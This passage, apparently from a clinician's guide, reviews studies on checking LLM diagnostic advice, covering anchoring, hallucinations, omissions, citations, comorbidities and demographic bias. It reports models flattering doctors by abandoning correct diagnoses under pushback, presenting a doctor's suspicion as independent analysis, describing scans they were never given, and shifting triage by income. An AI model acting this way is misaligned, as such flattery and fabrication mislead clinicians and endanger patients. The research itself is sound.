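Doctors can bias the model too. In a study by Everett and colleagues, the model was instructed to disregard the doctor's input and produce an independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, that analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when the doctor did.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) then measured the effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 configurations of eight models, 20 times each. In one version, the model received only the case. In a second, it also received an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps that included the right diagnosis. In a third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and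 replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

On average, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes and 5.4 points less often with the misleading notes. The drop depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting did not fall at all. The gain from the expert's notes overstates how much the models help, because a model can copy the correct diagnosis from the expert's list, and a doctor who already has the right answer learns little from getting it back.

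The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps at least once in its 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro on the high setting repeated 11.1%.

This copying is hard to spot because the model presents the borrowed items as its own analysis. If a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia and mentions it in the question, the model may put pneumonia at the top of its list. The doctor then seems to have a second opinion in favour of pneumonia, but the model has only repeated the doctor's suspicion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of the same loop, in which the doctor's error shapes the model's confident answer, which then seems to confirm the error.

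Arguing with the model afterwards doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4o changed its wrong answer every time Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also changed its right answer 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its answer less often in both cases, after about 27% of the corrections and roughly 6% or 7% of the bad arguments. A hospital would have to test its own current model to know how it responds to each kind of argument.

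### What to leave out of the first prompt

The practical rule is to give the model the facts of the case and keep the doctor's interpretation out of the first prompt. For the woman with the swollen calf, the prompt would include her age, symptoms and when they began, examination findings, test results, medicines and confirmed illnesses. It would leave out:

- the diagnosis the doctor suspects, and any that a colleague, a referral letter or the patient's own chatbot has proposed
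- the tests and treatments the doctor is planning
- questions that contain an answer, such as "Could this be pneumonia?"

A better question is "What could explain this, which of the possibilities are dangerous, and what would tell them apart?" The doctor should start a new chat for each patient so that nothing from the last case carries over.

Even a neutrally worded prompt can reflect the doctor's opinion, because a doctor who suspects pneumonia will remember to mention the cough but may forget symptoms in the calf. It helps to include the findings that don't fit the suspected diagnosis. A tool that reads the hospital record may also pick up an opinion from the notes, such as an emergency doctor's "likely pneumonia". The same could happen with an independent opinion that the doctor saves in the chart before running the tool, so the doctor can write it somewhere the tool doesn't read and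 add it to the record afterwards.

Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before entering any human reasoning, at least for models that tend to conform. Doctors can still form an opinion first if they write it down and don't show it to the model, though Everett's trial didn't test that combination. The recommendation is based on good evidence that sharing opinions with models influences their answers, but none of these trials measured whether withholding those opinions leads to better care.

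After reading the AI's first answer, the doctor can give it their independent opinion and ask for the best case against it. It also helps to admit doubt. When Lopez and colleagues put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the misleading notes, the three models they tested regained the accuracy they had lost in listing the correct diagnosis and repeated far fewer of the mildly and moderately harmful suggestions. The improvement was smaller and less reliable for potentially fatal suggestions, so a doctor can't count on such a statement to prevent them.

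### Warning lights on AI advice

A hospital could also try to warn doctors which outputs to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation.

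The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the real benefit could be small or large. Because the physicians saw both warnings together, the trial can't show which one helped.

According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences registration for the trial, three models each rated their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, and the average set the colour of the traffic light. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange that it was above that but below 100%, and green that all three models were completely confident. One of the three was GPT-5.1 itself, so only the ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from a different model.

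Doctors may accept the light without thinking, as they might any other machine output. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a doctor working without the light would catch five of the errors. With the light, the doctor checks only the outputs marked red and catches every error among them. If the light turns red for seven of the errors, the doctor misses three instead of five. If it turns red for only four, the doctor misses six, which is worse than working without the light.

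Planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than natural ones. Because models learn from much of the same text, they may make the same mistake, and the light could then turn green on a wrong diagnosis. The accuracy figure can also mislead, because a model may score far higher on tidy test questions than on the ward. A red light on a correct recommendation could also lead a doctor to reject it. The trial's result still stands, but a hospital should measure how many real errors the light flags before relying on it, and doctors should write down their own opinion before looking at the colour.

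### The cost in time

In Everett's trial, physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when they went first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. For a doctor who sees 25 patients a day, going first would add between 24 and 38 minutes, or about 10 to 15 minutes if only ten of the AI's outputs needed a standard or close check.

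A short note would probably take less time than that, because the physicians in the trial had to write out three diagnoses with evidence for and against each. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time, which makes sense if a radiologist has to study the X-ray either way. AI advice can itself add time, as in the Spanish simulation, where consultations were 10.7% longer with live suggestions on the screen.

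Patients may value doctors forming their own opinion first. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 members of the German public to imagine eye consultations. People trusted decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of an image, but this difference disappeared when the doctor had assessed the case before looking at the AI's output. The order had no significant effect on whether participants would follow the advice.

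Doctors can't form their own opinion first if the software shows its answer as soon as they open the chart. Fogliato's team avoided this by hiding the AI's findings until the radiologist had given a provisional answer and clicked a button. A hospital could ask its vendor for the same feature, but a rushed doctor may type "unclear" just to see the AI's findings, and that entry would then be recorded as an independent opinion.

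## Checking the facts, the citations and the reasoning

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives this answer about the woman with breathlessness and a swollen calf:

> Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. She has a cough and a temperature of 38.4 °C. Her D-dimer is normal, which rules out a clot in the lung according to a study of 3,000 patients, so she can go home with antibiotics.

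A D-dimer is a blood test for the fragments that a dissolving clot leaves behind. The doctor can check this answer in five steps.

| Step | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Match each fact about the patient to the record | The cough and the normal D-dimer are there, but the temperature comes from an illness last year. Today's is 37.2 °C |
| 2. Open the citation behind the claim that drives the decision | The study exists, and in it a normal D-dimer did make a clot very unlikely |
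| 3. Compare the study's patients with this one | The study enrolled only people at low or moderate risk of a clot. Her swollen calf puts her at higher risk |
| 4. Check that the conclusion follows | Even if she has pneumonia, she could also have a clot |
| 5. Search for what is missing | The answer leaves out her calf |

In the second step, the doctor only needs to open the sources for the claim that would change the plan if it were false. Here that is the claim about the D-dimer, because without it nobody would send her home before a scan.

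The wrong temperature is a hallucination, a statement by the AI that is false or has no basis in the record or the cited source. The missing calf is an omission, a relevant diagnosis, test or fact that the output leaves out. Researchers don't all distinguish the two in the same way. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists seven kinds of medical hallucination, one of which includes neglecting facts the user supplied. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

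### Matching the facts to the record

Even a low hallucination rate per sentence can leave errors in many documents. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If errors fell at random at that rate, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853<sup>30</sup>).

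Some parts of an AI-generated summary need closer checking than others. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, most often in the plan, the part staff act on. GPT-4 is now an old model. In a later Stanford pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians reported hallucinations in only 2% of 100 hospital summaries but inaccuracies in 20%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

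Clinicians can miss most of the hallucinations in AI output. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of them caught none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might catch more. Still, staff may not become more careful on their own when a case is dangerous, so a hospital has good reason to decide in advance which outputs need a close check.

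How much clinicians catch also depends on the kind of error. A trial at a children's emergency department randomized 153 children to have their discharge documents drafted either in the usual way, from templates, or by an LLM. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, gives the results for the 58 AI drafts that the researchers could analyze:

| Error in the AI draft | Caught by clinicians |
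|---|---|
| Addition with no support in the record | 18 of 22 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 |

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably easier to miss because the abbreviation really is in the notes. In English-language records, "PE" can stand for pulmonary embolism or physical examination. If a doctor wrote "PE normal" after examining a patient and the model turned this into "no pulmonary embolism", the new phrase would look like a test result.

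The trial found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any final record, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so an edit is weak evidence that someone checked the whole draft. A safer habit is to compare each number, date, dose, side of the body and expanded abbreviation with the original entry rather than with one's memory of it.

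These checks are possible only if the person checking can see the original entry. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 Reddit discussions, mostly among nurses and other health workers, about discharging patients and about AI-written notes. Contributors described knowledge scattered across records, colleagues, families and what staff had seen at the bedside, while responsibility for releasing the patient could fall on one person. Reddit posts can't show how common this is, but a doctor who signs a summary for a patient they have never met, without access to the earlier notes, has little way to check its accuracy.

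### Opening the citation

Ashoo distinguishes three checks that people often treat as one. Confirming that a source exists and contains the claim is fairly quick. Judging whether the model's output correctly reflects the study's limits and the people it enrolled takes much longer, and judging whether several studies together justify the recommendation takes longer still. A recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is genuine, and Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians catch this kind of error.

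The best evidence on how citations affect doctors comes from the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions and became more accurate with an LLM's help. The system, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answered from the passages it found. Before deciding whether to change their own answers, the physicians marked whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. The researchers told them to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was correct.

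A supporting citation was a fairly good sign that CORA's answer was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But these figures imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers had a citation that most of the physicians thought supported them.

The study used two measures of how well physicians relied on the AI. Relative AI reliance covers only the decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and it is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer. Relative self-reliance covers only those where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and it is the share in which the physician kept the right answer. Ideally both would be 100%. They came out almost equal, at 64.3% and 64.6%, but the averages hide a large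 difference:

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance: switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance: kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had the correct answer almost always kept it when CORA gave a wrong answer with no apparent support, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

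These numbers are small, and the researchers recorded whether physicians found a citation supportive rather than assigning supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have read the passage more generously, so the doubt may have caused both the rating and the switch. The questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to attach good, irrelevant and contradictory sources to right and wrong answers at random. The study also had no group that used ordinary references, and part of the overall gain may come from thinking about a question twice.

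The researchers made checking easier than usual for the physicians by highlighting the relevant sentences, but harder by telling them not to look anything up elsewhere and expecting them to finish 16 questions in 20 to 30 minutes. A doctor on a ward can read the rest of the source if there is time.

Chanda and colleagues think the danger is passages that cover the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed for a correct answer. Clinicians can test for this by asking whether the passage would be just as true if the patient had the other diagnosis. For example, a paragraph explaining that pneumonia causes breathlessness is just as true when the patient has a clot, so it doesn't help the clinician choose between the two diagnoses.

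### Checking that the conclusion follows

Clinicians can also check whether the model's reasons favor its diagnosis over the alternatives. A cough can occur with pneumonia or with a clot in the lung, so it is weak evidence for either one over the other. In *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) recommend checking whether an AI's reasoning supports its conclusion and comparing its recommendation with independent sources before using it.

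Even a good argument may not show how the model reached its answer. If a model writes "pneumonia" first and its reasons afterwards, those reasons can't have produced the diagnosis. Models that write out their reasoning before answering avoid that problem, but that reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers asked 12 AI models questions about medical scans and other pictures, such as what tissue a microscope slide showed, but sometimes left out the picture. When it was missing, the models usually described one anyway and answered the question, as Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* reports. When the missing image was medical, the answers leaned towards diagnoses that need urgent follow-up. So a detailed description of a shadow on an X-ray doesn't prove that the model used the X-ray, and the doctor has to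 look at the image.

The explanation is still worth testing as an argument, because if the facts are true and the conclusion follows from them, it doesn't matter how the model came to write it. But the argument may cover only the evidence in its favour, so the doctor also has to look for what it leaves out.

AI explanations may do more harm than good for people with little experience. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 novice medical students in a diagnostic task. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) warn that learners may learn less deeply when they get fluent,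 ready-made answers.

The students' result shouldn't be applied to all doctors. Most physicians in the CORA study were experienced dermatology specialists, and they did benefit from correct advice, although the tasks in the two studies differed too much for a direct comparison. The student trial is more useful as a warning about supervision. A trainee who says the AI's explanation made sense hasn't yet checked anything, so a supervisor should ask which facts in the patient's record support it.

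### Searching for what is missing

A doctor can compare a hallucinated sentence with the record, but nobody can find an omission by reading the output alone, because every sentence in it may be true. The invented answer about pneumonia, for example, would read just as smoothly if both of the woman's calves were normal.

Omissions also seem to be the more dangerous kind of error in medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated the benefit or harm of every action a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 actions across all the cases. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. In an updated version of the study, following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on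 the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. Tools that search medical sources before answering made the fewest severe errors. The scoring was strict, and actions that were implied but not written in a model's answer often counted as omissions. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The percentages measure potential harm in a selected set of cases, so they don't predict how often patients would be injured in a clinic.

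Finding omissions is hard even with the source open. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in a medical document that an AI summary may have wrongly left out. In its test, three clinicians compared documents with their summaries and highlighted what was missing. They found 50.4% of the omissions without the tool. Their highlights and the tool's flags together caught 79.0%, but fewer than one flag in five pointed to a true omission. The clinicians had also co-written the study and knew to look for omissions, so a busy doctor who isn't looking for them would probably find fewer than half.

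For the same reason, user reports are likely to undercount omissions. In the Stanford pilot, physicians noted omissions in 25 of the 100 summaries. The researchers were reassured that physicians could identify omissions during review, but the physicians couldn't report the ones they missed. The omissions they did report are still a useful guide to where to look. Summaries tended to leave out plans for stable long-term conditions, and they often failed to convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that other diagnoses were possible. In Kornblith's older study, omissions were concentrated in the history of the complaint and the physical examination, where a swollen calf would be recorded.

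An AI tool can get facts wrong even when it is connected to the hospital record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that one tool built into the record regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of the patient's records.

The doctor therefore has to start from the patient and the record and work towards the output. One way is to close the output and list the patient's main symptoms, examination findings and abnormal results, then reopen it and cross off everything that the proposed diagnosis explains. In the example, the diagnosis explains the cough and breathlessness but not the problem in the calf. If the earlier independent opinion includes a dangerous diagnosis that is missing from the output, the doctor needs a reason from the record for dropping it.

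This comparison should run in both directions, because doctors also leave things out. Wu and colleagues also had 101 US generalist physicians answer two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, in randomized order. Access to AI modestly improved their plans, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate step that the physician left out of the plan.

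If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's alone. This means the physicians and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes, so a doctor who deletes a suggestion should be able to give a reason. The result doesn't show that doctors should accept every suggestion, because the scoring weighted severe omissions heavily and the raters ignored what an extra test costs the patient or the hospital.

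### Asking again, or asking another model

Asking an LLM the same question again takes little effort and sometimes exposes a problem, because its answers can vary. If the model ranks pneumonia first in one run and a blood clot first in the next, the doctor knows that it doesn't clearly favor either diagnosis, however confident each answer sounds.

Agreement between runs shows much less, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. A model that names pneumonia in 90% of its runs on this case will name it in all three runs about 73% of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>), whether or not the woman has pneumonia.

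Rewording the case is a tougher test. Wu and colleagues made changes that specialists had agreed should not affect the advice, such as adding an item to the medical history, and every model they tested did worse. If a change like that alters the diagnosis, the doctor shouldn't put much weight on either answer.

Running a second model is more useful than rerunning the first, but only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. The table compares two scenarios, one in which their errors are unrelated and one in which they share half of them. In both, when the two models are wrong about the same patient, they give the same wrong diagnosis.

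| | Unrelated errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the models agree | 820 | 900 |
| Cases where they agree on a wrong diagnosis | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that an agreed diagnosis is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| First model's errors that disagreement reveals | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

When the models share errors, their agreement lowers the chance of a wrong diagnosis only from 10% to 5.6%. That risk may be acceptable for a rash, but it is far too high for ruling out a clot. In both columns, the first model is wrong half the time when the models disagree, so a disagreement always deserves a closer look.

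Different AI models share some of their errors, but not all. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's advice, the result scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than when a model revised its own. The choice of model for the final revision affected scores more than this, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone. A hospital that wants a second model to review the first should therefore choose a strong one, preferably from a different company.

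A reviewing model can catch many errors and still miss enough to affect diagnoses. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, an AI agent working on simulated cases produced 728 hallucinations, such as invented measurements and statements the patient never made. A second model blocked 532 of them. The remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 149 cases, about 70% of the total.

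Two models will also tend to agree if they both work from the same mistake. In a Mount Sinai study, several models accepted a fake recommendation that researchers had planted in real discharge summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies*. If the doctor pastes the first model's answer into the second, the second may agree with it, as models often do with a doctor's opinion. To get a separate diagnosis, the doctor should first give the second model only the facts of the case. Once it has answered, the doctor can show it the first model's answer and ask what is missing.

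When two models give different diagnoses, it is usually better to find the fact they treat differently than to use a third model as a tiebreaker, because a vote among models is a poor way to settle a dangerous diagnosis. If one model factored in the patient's swollen calf and the other left it out, the doctor can examine her leg.

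## Checking against the patient's other illnesses, medicines and circumstances

An AI output can match the record, cite a sound study and still be wrong for the patient. Suppose the model now lists a clot as the most likely diagnosis for the woman with the swollen calf and recommends starting a blood thinner at once. The diagnosis is probably right, but if she was in hospital last week with a bleeding stomach ulcer, the treatment could kill her. The doctor may have left the ulcer out of the question because it seemed unrelated to her breathing.

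A comorbidity is an illness that a patient has besides the one the doctor is diagnosing. It can make a plausible AI output wrong in four ways.

| What the comorbidity does | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes how likely a disease is | Cancer makes clots more common, so a clot is a likelier cause of breathlessness in a patient who has it |
| Changes what a test result means | Kidney disease can keep troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, raised for months without a heart attack |
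| Mimics or hides symptoms | Long-standing diabetes can damage nerves, so a heart attack may cause little or no chest pain |
| Makes the recommended step dangerous | A blood thinner treats a clot but can be fatal for someone with a bleeding ulcer |

Treatment guidelines add to the problem because they mostly cover one disease at a time. Anti-inflammatory painkillers suit many people with arthritis but can worsen heart failure and kidney disease, so a patient with all three gets conflicting advice. Researchers have started to work on these conflicts, for example in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026). *CLIMB* (2026) is a benchmark for diagnosing several conditions in the same patient through conversation.

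Some evidence suggests that general-purpose LLMs struggle with such patients. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) describes ATLAS, a system that checks an older patient's medicines against a structured set of guideline rules before recommending anything. On a set of European cases, ATLAS beat the best commercial LLM by 53.73 points on a strict measure of success, but by only 14.63 points on an overall score for safety reasoning. The gap was probably wider on the strict measure because the commercial model got most of each decision right but often missed something, and one missed danger is enough to harm a patient. ATLAS's developers ran the comparison and an automated evaluator scored it, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

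### A checklist for the patient in front of the doctor

For an output that needs a close check, the doctor can go through seven items.

| Item | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Other illnesses | Does one of them explain the symptoms, or make a more dangerous diagnosis likelier? |
| Medicines | Could a drug cause this symptom, hide a sign (beta blockers slow the pulse) or clash with the proposed treatment? What does the patient take without a prescription? |
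| Kidney and liver function | Do recent results change the meaning of a test or the safe dose of a drug? |
| Pregnancy | Could the patient be pregnant? Pregnancy makes clots more common and rules out some drugs |
| Frailty | Could the patient tolerate the test or treatment? Could there be a serious infection without a fever? |
| Recent procedures | Could this be a complication, such as a clot after surgery? Is bleeding now more likely? |
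| The patient's goals | Would the patient want the treatment that this test might lead to? |

The doctor then compares the answers with what the model received. If the ulcer was missing from the prompt, the doctor can add it and run the case again in a new chat. If the model was told about the ulcer and still recommended the blood thinner, that is a discrepancy. For drug interactions, consulting a pharmacist or an ordinary interaction checker is safer than asking the model again.

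A tool's published accuracy may not apply to a patient with several illnesses. Abdelqader and colleagues want developers to report performance separately for people with comorbidities. A doctor who can't find these figures should rely less on the output.

### How kidney disease changes a troponin result

Suppose a patient has chest pain that isn't typical of a heart attack, and the doctor puts the pre-test probability at 10%. The troponin comes back raised, and the model puts a heart attack first. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. (These numbers are for illustration.)

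Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are having a heart attack and 900 are not. The test is raised in 95 of the 100 (0.95 × 100) and in 180 of the 900 (0.20 × 900). So 275 patients have a raised result, and about 35% of them (95 of 275) are having a heart attack.

If all 1,000 patients had kidney disease, the test's specificity would fall to 50%. It would still detect 95 heart attacks, but it would also be positive in 450 of the 900 patients without one.

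| | Specificity 80% | Specificity 50% (kidney disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, troponin raised | 95 | 95 |
| No heart attack, troponin raised | 180 | 450 |
| All patients with a raised result | 275 | 545 |
| Chance that a raised result means a heart attack | 95 ÷ 275 = 35% | 95 ÷ 545 = 17% |

Neither figure alone rules out a heart attack. Even 17% is about one in six, which is higher than the 10% the doctor started with. A doctor who says "that's just her kidneys" and sends the patient home underestimates the risk, whereas a model that ignores her kidneys overestimates it.

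The 10% pre-test probability may also be too low, because kidney disease makes heart disease more common. If it were 20%, the test would be raised in 190 of 200 patients with a heart attack and 400 of 800 without one, so the chance of a heart attack given a raised test would be 190 ÷ 590, or 32%. The two effects of the kidney disease would then almost cancel out. The doctor therefore has to work out which number a comorbidity changes, not just notice that it matters.

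More tests can settle whether a raised troponin level comes from a heart attack or kidney disease. Doctors usually record the heart's electrical activity and repeat the troponin test a few hours later, because a heart attack makes the level rise or fall while kidney disease tends to leave it steady. They decide separately how probable a heart attack must be before treatment makes sense.

### Circumstances that change the diagnosis or the plan

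Social determinants of health are circumstances such as housing, income, language and access to care that affect illness and treatment. Clinicians should check for them as they would for a comorbidity, because they too can make a disease more likely or a recommended step unworkable.

| Circumstance | How it can change the diagnosis | How it can change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Tuberculosis spreads easily in a crowded shelter | The patient may have nowhere cool to keep insulin |
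| Income | High blood sugar may mean that the patient is rationing insulin | The patient may not be able to afford the drug |
| Language | Without an interpreter, "dizzy" may mean faint, spinning or weak | The patient may not understand when to come back |
| Transport | A patient who took a day to arrive may have a more advanced illness | The patient may miss a scan booked for tomorrow |
| Exposure at work | Years of cutting stone can scar the lungs | Treatment may do little if the patient goes back to the dust |

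One way to tell whether a detail in a patient's record is useful or only a label is to explain how it connects to the illness or the plan. If a homeless patient sleeps in a shelter where two people have tuberculosis, that is a reason to move tuberculosis up the list of possible diagnoses, but his homelessness is no reason to move a heart attack down it. Age and sex are often relevant because they change how likely many diseases are. Race seldom is, though ancestry affects the chance of some inherited conditions, such as sickle cell disease, which a blood test can confirm.

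### Experiments that change only the label

The largest of these experiments appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Their advice changed only occasionally with the patient's background, but they recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income ones.

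The bias sometimes meant more care, which can also do harm if it includes an unnecessary procedure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found that language models gave poorer patients more urgent advice. Every version of the test case described a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of raised pressure in the skull. Only the patient's insurance, job or housing changed, and each model answered each version 30 times. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 23% of answers when the patient had a "nicer" postcode and 73% when the patient was uninsured or lived in public housing.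 Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 63% of answers for patients with private insurance and 100% for one uninsured group. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in nearly all its answers, with a 13-point difference between versions.

Wong argues that these symptoms needed urgent assessment whoever had them, so the models were sending too few of the richer patients. This seems right, though Wong accepts that there is a fair reason to consider insurance. An uninsured American may not be able to get a prompt appointment, while an emergency department must treat people whether or not they can pay, and doctors take this into account when they plan a patient's care. A practical rule is to ask the model first how dangerous the symptoms are, regardless of insurance, and then which plan this patient can follow, where insurance may matter a great deal.

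Even without an explicit label, a ZIP code can change a model's advice. When Wong gave only a ZIP code, Gemini recommended the emergency room for 75.1% of patients from poorer areas and 63.7% of those from richer ones, with a gap in the same direction in all six pairs of areas. The other two models showed no reliable effect. None of Gemini's 2,100 written explanations mentioned cost, income or location, so a doctor could not have detected the difference by reading them. Telling the model to ignore where patients lived roughly halved the gap, to 5.8 percentage points.

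The newest results on race are more reassuring. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, varied race and sex in written cases of patients in pain by stating them or by changing the patient's name. Their larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and every difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than one point out of ten. But in a smaller study of four models, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid.

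The choice of model made a far larger difference. For the same white male patient, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. However, the short cases and fixed reply format may have left less room for bias than a real consultation would. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were also among those companies' smaller ones.

### How much of a change is just noise

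These studies probably disagree partly because of how they count changed answers. Many report how often an answer changes when the label does, but LLMs also change their answers when the input stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this by running 16 invented cases ten times each. In a pilot, their system recommended intensive care for a patient with a raised troponin in one run but not in the next, although the inputs were identical.

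Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one phrase at a time to 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) put demographic phrases in front of medical questions as a stress test. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added demographic details to requests to interpret dental X-rays.

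| Experiment | What changed | How often the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Aljohani and colleagues | A phrase about the patient's background or the hospital | 5.3% to 41.2%, depending on the model |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | A demographic phrase | 20.3% overall |
| *Demographic prompt cues* | Demographic details | Diagnosis: 3.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 7.4% (GPT-5.4), 14.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Nothing | 2.5% to 23.7%, depending on the model |

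Subtracting the last row from the others wouldn't be valid, because the models and tasks differ. But a model that changes its answer 10% of the time when a label changes may not be responding to the label.

Randomness can't explain most of the changes that Aljohani and colleagues found, because nearly all their models gave the same answer every time to the same input. But adding any words at all had an effect, so the direction of the changes is more revealing than the totals. Qwen2.5-7B changed its urgency rating in 19% of cases when told that the family spoke English and in 26% when told that they needed an interpreter. "English" mostly made the rating less urgent and "interpreter" mostly made it more urgent, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to ignore language, insurance and housing.

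The researchers also trained a version of the same model on triage cases, and it changed its rating in only 5.3% of cases. It still responded when they added real danger signs, so it hadn't just learned to ignore everything new. Worryingly, though, it rated 10.5% of the children as less urgent when the researchers added that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend.

### Wording that carries a judgment

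A doctor's choice of words can influence a model more than the patient's race does. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on descriptions of patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They replaced neutral phrases with judgmental ones but kept the vital signs and test results the same. For instance, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient "is insisting" on it.

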